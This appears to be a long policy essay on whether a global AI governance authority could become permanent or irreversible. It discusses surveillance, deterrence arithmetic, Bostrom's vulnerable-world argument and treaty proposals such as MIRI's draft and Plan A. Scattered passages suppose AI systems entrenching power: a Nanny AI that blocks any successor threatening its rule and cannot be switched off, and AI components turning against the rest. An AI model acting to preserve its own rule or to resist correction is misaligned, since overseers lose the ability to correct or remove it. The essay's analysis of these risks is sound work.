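In December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled for him in Bucharest. He expected applause and was visibly shocked when people jeered. He was dead within four days. Ceauşescu faced what Wintrobe (1998), in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship*, calls the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, so a powerful ruler knows little about how much support he really has. Wintrobe (2001) concludes that a dictator can't rely on repression alone.

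Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make rulers' mistakes worse, even if it watches everybody. Chinese officials whose promotion depended on economic growth often manipulated the growth figures. During a campaign against rural poverty, some moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics. AI trained on such data would reproduce the officials' distortions. AI trained on arrest records would send police back to the same groups, and the new arrests would seem to confirm its predictions. People in a democracy can protest against such errors with some chance of success, but in a dictatorship the rulers may remain unaware of them.

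*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes some direct evidence for this. Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. People who expect censorship avoid saying what the censor most needs to recognise, and giving the model more of their posts hardly improved it. The model improved significantly when Yang added uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter.

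A worldwide authority that censored everyone would have no equivalent of Twitter to learn from. A commenter on Farrell's article recalled an old joke that after communism conquered the world, the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist to find out what things cost.

Searching a whole population for rebels also produces many false alarms. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If the system is 99% accurate, it will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can investigate everyone flagged and make enemies, or ignore the alerts and miss the rebels. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this.

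That is true of a single test, but an authority could use several. If it gave the people it had flagged a second, equally accurate test based on independent evidence, only about 100 innocent people would remain, and a third such test would leave about one. AI systems might have time to investigate 10,000 people thoroughly, which human police rarely do. In practice the tests would share some errors, and people would learn to avoid what triggered them, so repeated testing would work less well than these figures suggest. The problem would still be much smaller than in the first calculation.

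An AI authority could also watch what people do instead of trying to discover what they think. To stay in power, it mainly has to notice anyone gathering the means to remove it, such as chips, electricity, weapons and skilled engineers. Meters and cameras can record these even if people hide their opinions, and AI could read the meters without relying on reports from local officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying known individuals in controlled settings, which is closer to this task than guessing who in a crowd might rebel.

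Rulers may not even need good information. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models a ruler who sees signs of public support and has to decide whether to call out the security forces. In an invented example, he has a 30% chance of being popular. Popular rulers always get cheers, while unpopular ones get them 10% of the time in a mild regime and 90% of the time in a harsh one. Cheers then raise the chance that he is popular to 81% in the mild regime but only to 32% in the harsh one, where he learns almost nothing from them.

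But a harsh regime already pays its security forces, so calling them out costs the ruler little extra. In the model, a sufficiently repressive ruler always calls them out and survives. The rulers who fall are moderately repressive ones who gamble that the cheers are sincere, as Ceauşescu did. This result assumes that the forces always win once the ruler calls them out. In Romania the army changed sides, but an authority with obedient machines would fit that assumption better.

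Ignorance could also lead an authority into disastrous policies. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, describes a vicious circle. Repression makes losing power worse for a dictator, so he promotes loyal people over competent ones, and they make worse decisions. AI might break the circle by giving him advisers that are both loyal and competent, if he listens to them. If he doesn't, his subjects will suffer from his mistakes without necessarily gaining a way to remove him. In Iran, cameras failed to make women cover their hair or to keep millions of protesters at home in January 2026, but the government survived by shooting people.

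### An authority divided against itself

In December 1991, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed an agreement declaring that the Soviet Union no longer existed. Gorbachev objected, but the republics had their own parliaments and governments, and he could not stop them. A global AI authority would also have members, competing departments and many AI systems, and any of them might turn against the rest.

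Each member country would also be divided internally. Friedman points out that an American president who wanted to join such an authority would have to deal with private laboratories, a Congress that controls spending, courts that protect property, and states that influence energy supplies. A later Congress or president might want to leave. Local officials can also use a central system for their own purposes. The Chinese government created health codes to control covid, but in 2022, when a banking scandal in Henan province led depositors to plan a protest, officials reportedly turned the depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling.

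Bargains inside the authority would be hard to trust. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (Magaloni, 2008) discusses dictators who offer seats in a legislature to groups that threaten to rebel. After a group accepts, the dictator can ignore its demands or take the seat away, so the group still has a reason to conspire. A country that gave up its laboratories in return for a seat on an AI authority's board would be in the same position.

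The AI systems might also disagree with each other. A system that audits the authority's accounts would have different instructions from one that enforces its bans, and nobody can yet be sure that even identical systems would keep the same values.

Internal division ends an authority only if some part of it wants to leave or overthrow the rest and has the means to do so. The Soviet republics had the means, since they had territory and officials who obeyed them. In Nazi Germany, by contrast, the party, the SS and the ministries fought one another constantly, which made Hitler more important because he settled their disputes. Departments that disagree about everything else may still want the authority to continue, because their budgets depend on it.

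Disagreement can even protect an authority. If closing it takes a two-thirds vote of the members, an even split will keep it open. Something similar happened in Bosnia, where governments that mostly wanted the High Representative's office to close could not agree on when. Whether internal conflict frees people from an authority therefore depends less on how many factions there are than on whether any of them controls troops, electricity or chips that the others need.

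### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more basic reason for doubt. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Researchers may invent a new method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people have to change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until owners rebuilt them around the production line.

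Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. On this view, no project could automate the economy and the army before other countries noticed and responded.

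Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI would be far more capable than people who have AI tools of their own. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an authority could not foresee every revolt or talk people out of joining one. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test, because they don't count experiments in which people give a small sum to charity, which many people do willingly. If an AI raised more money than professional fundraisers, that would not refute the prediction, but it would make it seem less likely to hold.

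The rapid growth in AI's abilities up to late 2026 doesn't refute the wider theory either, since the theory allows for methods to improve at any speed. Rapid adoption in important jobs would be better evidence against it, but the economic evidence has mostly supported the theory. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that economic growth was still average and unemployment was still below 5%.

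They also report that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best private ones, and that rival states can match the leaders within months. This is a serious problem for the idea of a lasting monopoly. But developers can keep their best systems private, so comparisons between published models may understate the gap. How much a lead of a few months matters also depends on the speed of progress. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if AI's capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

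The gap is small today partly because researchers publish their methods, companies compete and anyone may train a model. A global AI authority would exist to restrict these things, and the main disagreement is about whether it could. Miotti thinks governments could control AI through the chip supply, while Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and that training keeps getting cheaper. They conclude that governments could stop the spread of AI only with increasingly draconian measures. If they are right, an authority would either fail or have to watch people much more closely. Failure would support the sceptics, but closer surveillance is close to what people who worry about irreversibility expect.

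Slow adoption is also less of an obstacle to an authority than to a hospital. An authority needs AI that works in its own laboratories, inspections and security forces, so it doesn't have to wait for millions of businesses to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI developers already rely heavily on AI. They leave military uses out of their analysis. In the later essay they add that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption, as could an authority that used AI to attack.

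*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still become unlike earlier technologies later. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this, since they describe the outcome they consider most typical without giving it a probability, and say they don't know what would follow it. Their evidence makes a sudden takeover in the next few years less likely, but an authority founded in the 2030s might have decades to automate.

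### Not forever, or not for generations

Even if no authority could last forever, one could outlast many of its subjects. An authority with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would almost certainly fall within 1,000 years, but a child born under it who lived to 80 would have a 45% chance of never seeing it end. North Korea's government dates from 1948, and very few North Koreans can remember living under another.

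An authority can also be irreversible without being permanent. A software fault that destroys it in its 300th year doesn't help people who want to remove it in its 50th. In a collapse, unlike a removal, people could not choose the date or prepare a successor. If the authority had been holding back dangerous AI, they would face that danger as soon as it collapsed.

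## The case for making the authority permanent

Because a collapse would release whatever danger the authority had been holding back, some people might prefer an authority that can't collapse and that nobody can abolish. Much of the material for this argument comes from Bostrom, although he doesn't draw that conclusion. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he argues that a single highest authority could solve problems that may be unsolvable among independent powers. It could stop arms races, prevent a rush to use up the resources of space, and keep a country that made a technological breakthrough from harming everyone else.

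A singleton could be a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that guaranteed security in the background and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, and that the singleton might then be stable forever. He also names the main danger, which is that a bad singleton would face none of the outside pressures that can change a bad country.

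### The urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

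He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard couldn't have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but a few people would still have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

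An invention could devastate civilization in several ways:

- **Easy destruction.** Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, as in the Szilard story.
- **Tempting destruction.** A few powerful actors gain from doing something disastrous, such as striking first in a nuclear war. Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence here, if the leading developer has to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless.
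- **Small harms that add up.** Millions of people each do a little damage, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- **Accident.** Everyone expects an invention to be safe, and everyone is wrong.

Bostrom hypothesizes that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

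### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks that managing to do it would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%, since a handful of such people could be enough to cause it.

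That leaves policing good enough to catch almost anyone who prepares an attack, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person each year, the total would be less than 1% of world output. Global governance would stop states from using a black-ball technology destructively and compel reluctant states to police their own citizens.

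Bostrom concedes that such powers could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Even a surveillance system kept on standby would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because the wrong person could switch it on. But a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one built in a panic, and Bostrom gives no overall verdict.

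The argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle the most dangerous disputes between states, not control over the rest of life. But it doesn't require the authority to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in theory fill this role.

Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, says that people urgently made similar arguments for world government from 1914 to 1960, in response to ever deadlier weapons. Those efforts failed, but he expects AI to set up a world government of its own. He says the result could be a libertarian paradise, a totalitarian nightmare, or both.

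### The arithmetic of existential security

Ord uses the term *existential security* for a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. Keeping the risk low matters because small annual risks accumulate. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct each year, it has a 90% chance of surviving a century, but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

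Suppose an authority eliminated the risk for a century and then closed, and the risk returned to 0.1% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving the 1,000 years would rise from 37% to only 41%. The authority would have delayed extinction by a century on average without making eventual extinction less certain. That delay would still be very valuable to the people who lived during it.

For humanity to have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, the risk would also need to keep falling, not just stay low. At a constant risk of 0.001% a year, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 years but only a 37% chance of surviving 100,000. If the yearly risk instead started at 0.1% and halved every century, humanity would have about an 82% chance of never going extinct. Existential security therefore depends on steady improvement in safety, which a ruler who never changes may be badly placed to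 provide.

### From low risk to a permanent authority

Someone who wanted to get from existential security to an irreversible authority could argue as follows:

1. Some inventions could wipe out humanity, and advanced AI may be one of them.
2. The danger will never pass.
3. Only a single worldwide authority can keep the risk low.
4. If people could remove the authority, they would sooner or later do so, and the risk would rise again.
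5. However long the authority lasted, it would do less harm than it prevented.
6. Therefore the authority should be irreversible.

Bostrom's hypothesis supports the claim about extinction less than it seems to, because he counts an event as devastating if it kills 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. Survivors of such a disaster could rebuild and set up an authority they had earlier refused. An argument for an authority that nobody can ever correct works only if the danger is extinction or something equally final. Ord estimates, by judgement rather than measurement, that the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 is one in six, or about 0.18% a year over a full century.

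### Will the danger pass?

Bostrom himself says that a vulnerability ends once people have the means to prevent the harm, and that it lasts forever only if no defence is possible. The defence against dangerous AI projects might be other AI that is reliably aligned and can detect or block them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid progress brings, but not those that arrive before it does. Agreements to share power, for example, may be possible only before anyone has overwhelming power.

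The philosopher David Thorstad questions the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now and will later fall. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he shows that the value of reducing risk today depends heavily on this hypothesis. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, and reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, the same reduction is worth about sixteen centuries. If the danger lasts twenty centuries before the drop, the reduction is worth less than half a century.

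Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall. Some people hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they give few details of how this would cut the risk enough. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology, not consumption, causes most of the risk, and that safety research can also create dangers. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand.

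If Thorstad is right, a temporary authority would only postpone disaster, which helps the case for permanence. But he also doubts that institutions founded today could still be reducing risk millions of years from now. Even one that did would have to be extremely effective. In his model, cutting a 20% risk by 90% in every future century is worth only 45 centuries. To make it worth about 5,000, an authority would have to cut the risk by 99.9%. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by putting civilization under a single controller, because it raises too many questions for one paper. Defenders of a permanent authority have this possibility in mind, so his criticism doesn't address their best hope.

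An authority over AI would also leave other dangers unaddressed. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists ignoring this background risk as one of the mistakes. If AI caused half of the 0.1% yearly risk, removing that half forever would raise humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years from 37% to 61%. To raise it much further, the authority would also need power over biology and weapons, which would bring it close to being a world government.

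### Could several institutions keep the risk low?

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have them. Bostrom partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts for this. He also suggests measures against engineered diseases, such as checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. None of these measures requires a single world authority.

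But the same history shows how badly independent states cooperate. The superpowers knew a nuclear war could destroy them both but still built about 70,000 warheads between them. Bostrom adds that slow negotiation might be fatal if an invention became dangerous within days. This is a good reason to prepare institutions in advance, but it doesn't show that they have to be permanent.

Whether several institutions are safer than one depends on how their powers are divided. If two independent inspectorates check the same laboratory and each misses 10% of violations, only 1% of violations escape both. But if each of 200 countries polices only its own territory, with a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 13%. Separate bodies with overlapping powers could avoid this weakness without giving any one of them the final say.

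### Would people abolish an authority they still needed?

A removable authority could last as long as people kept renewing it. Anyone who thinks the authority must be permanent has to believe that people would make a disastrous mistake about whether to renew it, and that the authority would make fewer disastrous mistakes than they would.

Suppose an authority cuts the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.01%. If it is permanent, humanity has about a 10% chance of going extinct within 1,000 years, compared with 63% if there is no authority. If people can abolish it, they might spend ten years of every century without one. If the risk during those gaps is 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction rises to about 17%, so the gaps do limited harm.

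But countries might use a gap to race to build the AI the authority had banned. If this raised the risk to 1% a year during gaps, the chance of extinction over the 1,000 years would be about 67%, slightly higher than with no authority. The best argument for permanence is therefore that interruptions could be extremely dangerous. A successor ready to take over immediately would remove most of this danger.

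### The risk that the authority itself brings

Thorstad quotes Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential. Permanent misrule could easily qualify. An authority with a 0.1% chance each year of becoming irreversibly tyrannical would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years, so it would have replaced one existential risk with another of the same size.

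The authority could also be wrong from the start. Its charter might forbid the research that would have made AI safe, and if the authority were irreversible, the ban would stay in force even after everyone knew it was a mistake.

### A guardian that is meant to leave

An authority could instead be strong for a limited time, while people develop better defences. In a well-known proposal of this kind, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) imagines an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would block dangerous technologies while people worked out how to build much more capable AI safely, and would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

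Goertzel considers a permanent limit on new technology undesirable and compares the AI to a nanny who leaves when the children have grown up. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), discusses both a Nanny that only delays vastly superhuman AI and one that prevents it forever.

The Nanny's designers would write the deadline into its goals and give it a strong inhibition against changing them, so no board could vote to extend its rule. But another of its goals would be to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to do its work, and a more intelligent AI is an obvious example. People would therefore need its permission to develop its successor. The successor would also be an AI, so the Nanny's rule could end on time without people regaining control.

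If nobody has learned to build a safe successor after 200 years, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more, perhaps with a better condition for handing over. If people relaunched it every time, the authority would in effect be permanent. A fixed term would end whether or not the danger had passed, while a condition such as "when a safe successor exists" could keep the Nanny in power indefinitely, much as unmet conditions have kept the Bosnian office open.

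The Nanny would also be irreversible during its term. Goertzel imagines being asked what would happen if people discovered a fatal flaw just after switching it on, when they could no longer undo it, and his whole answer is "Oops." He hopes that a goal of listening to thoughtful critics would help, but admits that the Nanny might misinterpret that goal too.

A safe Nanny may also be very hard to build. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that building one would require solving most of the problems of building a fully safe superintelligence. If so, anyone able to build the Nanny would have little need for it. Goertzel thinks the Nanny would be much easier to build, because it wouldn't have to keep its goals while rapidly making itself more intelligent.

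### How bad and how likely misrule would have to be

The case for permanence fails if the added chance of permanent misrule, multiplied by how bad misrule is compared with extinction, exceeds the reduction in the chance of extinction. For example, if misrule is twice as bad as extinction and permanence lowers the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, the case fails when permanence raises the chance of misrule by more than 5 points.

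The table shows this rule applied to the thousand-year example. If a permanent authority raises the chance of permanent misrule by more than the figure given, it is worse than the alternative.

| Permanent misrule is | Compared with no authority | Compared with a removable one, 0.1% yearly risk in gaps | Compared with a removable one, 1% yearly risk in gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as extinction | Never worse | 16% | Never worse |
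| As bad as extinction | 54% | 8% | 57% |
| Twice as bad | 27% | 4% | 29% |
| Ten times as bad | 5% | 0.8% | 6% |

People will disagree about how bad misrule would be. Most would prefer a dull, censorious government to extinction, but a regime that tortured much of the population for thousands of years could be far worse than extinction.

Comparing a permanent authority only with no authority overstates the case for permanence, because a removable authority could provide much of the same protection. If the gaps were fairly safe and misrule were as bad as extinction, a permanent authority would have to keep its yearly chance of going permanently bad below about one in 12,000. Caplan's admittedly rough guess of a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism under a single world state is about three times the 8% limit in the table, but well below the 57% limit that applies if every gap sets off a dangerous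 race. Anyone who wants to avoid a permanent authority therefore has a strong reason to make the gaps short and safe.

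## Keeping the authority removable while its enforcement stays credible

Dismissing a global AI authority would be less dangerous if a successor were ready to take over. But the right to dismiss the authority can weaken it even while it is in place. To be deterred from racing to build forbidden AI, a government has to believe that the authority will be there to punish it. If the members can close the authority, that government may try to get it closed before the punishment arrives.

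The UN Security Council set up a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria, with a mandate that would expire unless the Council renewed it. In October 2017, the team reported that Syria's government had released sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed three attempts to extend the mandate, and the team closed in November.

The political scientist Barry Weingast described a related dilemma. A government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to take its citizens' wealth. His solution was for citizens to agree beforehand on what counts as an abuse, so that they all resist when the government commits one. A constitution can help by defining those abuses clearly.

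The dilemma is harder for an AI authority, because its members might unite against it for doing its job. Its charter would have to define abuse narrowly. For example, closing a laboratory would not count as abuse, but refusing to show other members the evidence for closing it would.

### How much removability deterrence can stand

Suppose a state gains *G* by cheating and loses *L* if the authority punishes it. The authority punishes cheating with probability *p*, unless somebody removes the authority first, which happens with probability *r*. The state's expected loss is *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, and cheating leaves it worse off on average if this is greater than *G*.

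Let *G* be 10, *L* be 30 and *p* be 0.5. If nobody can remove the authority, the expected loss is 15, so the state does better by obeying. If the chance of removal is one third, the expected loss falls to 10, and any higher chance makes cheating worthwhile. In general, deterrence fails once *r* exceeds 1 − *G*/(*pL*).

| Gain from cheating | Loss if punished | Chance of punishment | Deterrence fails if the chance of removal exceeds |
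|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 40% | 17% |
| 10 | 30 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 30 | 90% | 63% |
| 10 | 60 | 50% | 67% |
| 20 | 30 | 50% | Cheating pays even if removal is impossible |

Better inspections can therefore make up for a higher chance of removal. Heavier punishments can too, but an authority that can inflict them is more dangerous if it turns against its members. In the last row, making the authority permanent would not help, because the punishment is too small or too unlikely.

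Deterrence depends on the chance that the authority is removed between the offence and the punishment. If members have a 10% chance of dissolving the authority each year, there is a 65% chance that they will do so within ten years. But if punishment takes three months, a cheating state has less than a 3% chance of escaping it because the authority has been dissolved. An authority can therefore be easy to remove over a decade and still deter cheating, provided that it punishes quickly and its members dissolve it slowly.

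A cheating state can raise its chance of escaping punishment by bribing or threatening other members. It may also hope that the forbidden AI will make it too powerful to punish. A fine that arrives two years later won't deter a government that expects to dominate the world within a year, so the authority has to act before the forbidden system is finished.

### Why notice should be longer than breakout time

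A state can also try to escape punishment by leaving. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events and give three months' notice, but no one else has to accept its reasons.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, it ended the suspension and said it would be out of the treaty the next day. It already had about 8,000 spent fuel rods, from which it could extract plutonium within months.

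Suppose a state's breakout time is eight months. If the state gives three months' notice of withdrawal and starts work the same day, the inspectors have to leave with five months of work still to go, and that work breaks no rule that still binds the state. With twelve months' notice, inspectors would be present for the whole eight months, and the other members could punish the work as a violation. If the state waited until it had left before starting, the others would have twenty months' warning in total.

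A warning is only useful if other countries act on it. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after its first nuclear test in October 2006, more than three and a half years after the country announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A year's notice might not have led the Council to act sooner.

Breakout from an AI agreement could be faster than from a nuclear one, because a country might already have the chips it needed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges that letting countries keep their chips may make breakout time too short. Getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen it to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing AI.

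The draft agreement lets countries keep the chips, subject to inspection. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every group of chips more powerful than sixteen NVIDIA H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025). A country that did this would have a much longer breakout time when it left.

Even after leaving the agreement, the country would still be subject to the ban. If the members had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack its computing sites. A country leaving because the authority had become abusive would have to surrender its best computers to the governments it was trying to escape.

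A fixed notice period can also become too short. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could suddenly shorten breakout time. The charter could tie the notice period to current estimates of breakout time, but the authority should not be the only one making those estimates, since it would have a reason to make leaving slow.

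### Three plans and their rules for ending

Of three recent plans, the MIRI draft is the closest to a finished treaty. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's scenario of a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a short draft treaty for a joint project led by the United States. Unlike the other two plans, Forethought's would have the project itself build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

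| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Forethought's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Until about 2040 in the scenario | At most five years after AGI, and no later than 2045 |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice and loss of large chip clusters | Either power can pull out, at the risk of losing its computers | No clause |
| Amendment | Consensus of the Executive Council | No settled procedure | Two thirds of votes |
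| Dissolution | No procedure | No procedure, but the deal can collapse | Members must agree on a replacement |

The MIRI draft would ban using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train an AI system, less than a tenth of the amount used to train GPT-4. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore their suggestions, and any amendment it adopted would take effect without their approval.

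In practice, either the United States or China could probably end the agreement by withdrawing, since it would make little sense without both. Nobody else could. The need for consensus protects each from the other, but it doesn't protect anyone else if both countries agree to abuse their power.

When the two disagree, the outcome depends on the decision. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the head of the agreement's technical body can change important limits in an emergency, but the changes last no more than thirty days unless the Council approves them. A deadlock therefore restores the old limits. Medium-sized training runs need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a deadlock stops the training.

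A deadlock over inspections would help a cheater. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so either power could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft partly compensates by letting each member act on credible evidence without waiting for the Council, which reviews any attack afterward. But condemning an attack would presumably also take consensus, so an attacker with a seat on the Council could block the condemnation.

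Plan A relies on the two powers being able to hurt each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, they would jointly control the supply of new chips and put all chips in data centres that both could audit. The agreement is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the computers could be disabled or destroyed if the deal collapsed. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction", and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes it as a way to keep AI progress reversible.

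This is an unusual solution to the problem of removal, because the punishment doesn't depend on any authority surviving. A country could leave, but it would risk losing the computers that made leaving attractive. If it values the gain from cheating at 10 and the loss of its computers at 100, the threat deters it as long as the other side is more than 10% likely to carry it out.

That likelihood could fall as AI became more important, making the threat less credible even as the punishment grew more severe each year. Destroying a rival's computers would invite retaliation in kind, and once a government's hospitals, factories and payments ran on its own computers, it might tolerate a good deal of cheating rather than risk losing them.

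**Forethought's draft** would require the founders, the United States and eight allies, to replace the interim arrangement within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The delay is meant to let people design a better permanent arrangement after more thought and with help from advanced AI. But five years may be too long. In the growth example described earlier, an authority whose capability doubled every six months caught up with the rest of the world in less than two years. At that pace, the members would be renegotiating after the project had stopped depending on them.

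The voting rules also favour the United States. It would hold 52% of the shares, enough to make ordinary decisions alone and to block any that need two thirds of the votes. Enforcement needs two thirds, so the project could not act against the United States without its consent.

Companies could buy some of the remaining shares but would get no votes. If companies held at least 22% of all shares, and only voting shares counted, the United States alone would have two thirds of the votes. Forethought's longer proposal would stop it from making major decisions alone by also requiring two thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty leaves that rule out.

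### What happened when Intelsat missed its deadline

Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed an interim agreement in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60% of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later.

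The members were supposed to have the permanent agreement in force by 1 January 1970. But the final article of the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) kept the interim agreement in effect until the permanent one replaced it. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late. During the delay, the United States kept its majority and an American company continued to manage the system.

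The United States eventually accepted a limit of 40% of the votes, and the American company gave up its role as manager. So the promise to renegotiate worked, even though it carried no penalty for delay. But Intelsat needed other countries to build or host ground stations, and the United States wanted those countries' goodwill in the Cold War. A project with superintelligence might need much less from its partners, and its leaders could benefit greatly from a three-year delay. Forethought's draft has a deadline like Intelsat's, but it doesn't settle what happens if the members miss it.

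### Objections to Plan A and to long pauses

When *Plan A* came out in July 2026, critics pointed out that it has elaborate arrangements for destroying computers but few for settling disputes before anyone destroys them. At one point in the scenario, a practice becomes forbidden when most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, agree that it is unsafe. Two rivals would want to know much more about how this would work before giving each other the means to wreck their economies. One author replied that they had debated how much structure to include, and that letting countries work things out case by case would still be better than the present situation.

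Cheating on an AI agreement may also be hard to recognise. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether a training run is dangerous. A government could act on a false alarm, or wait too long because the evidence was unclear. It might start the destruction on purpose if its own economy depended less on AI than its rival's. These objections apply to any treaty that relies on a single drastic punishment, and smaller penalties would help with all of them.

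Friedman objects to Plan A's proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each would be within easy reach of the other power. He argues that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land, when both have governments with their own interests. He also doubts that making both powers vulnerable would make the arrangement stable.

Another objection matters more for everyone outside the two governments. If a plan limits the power of the governments in charge, they could agree to remove those limits and keep the rest largely unchanged. Plan A's privacy rules are one such limit. Governments would have physical access to most AI computing, and critics saw little to stop them from reading what people asked their AI systems. People trying to organise against the authority would probably use those systems too.

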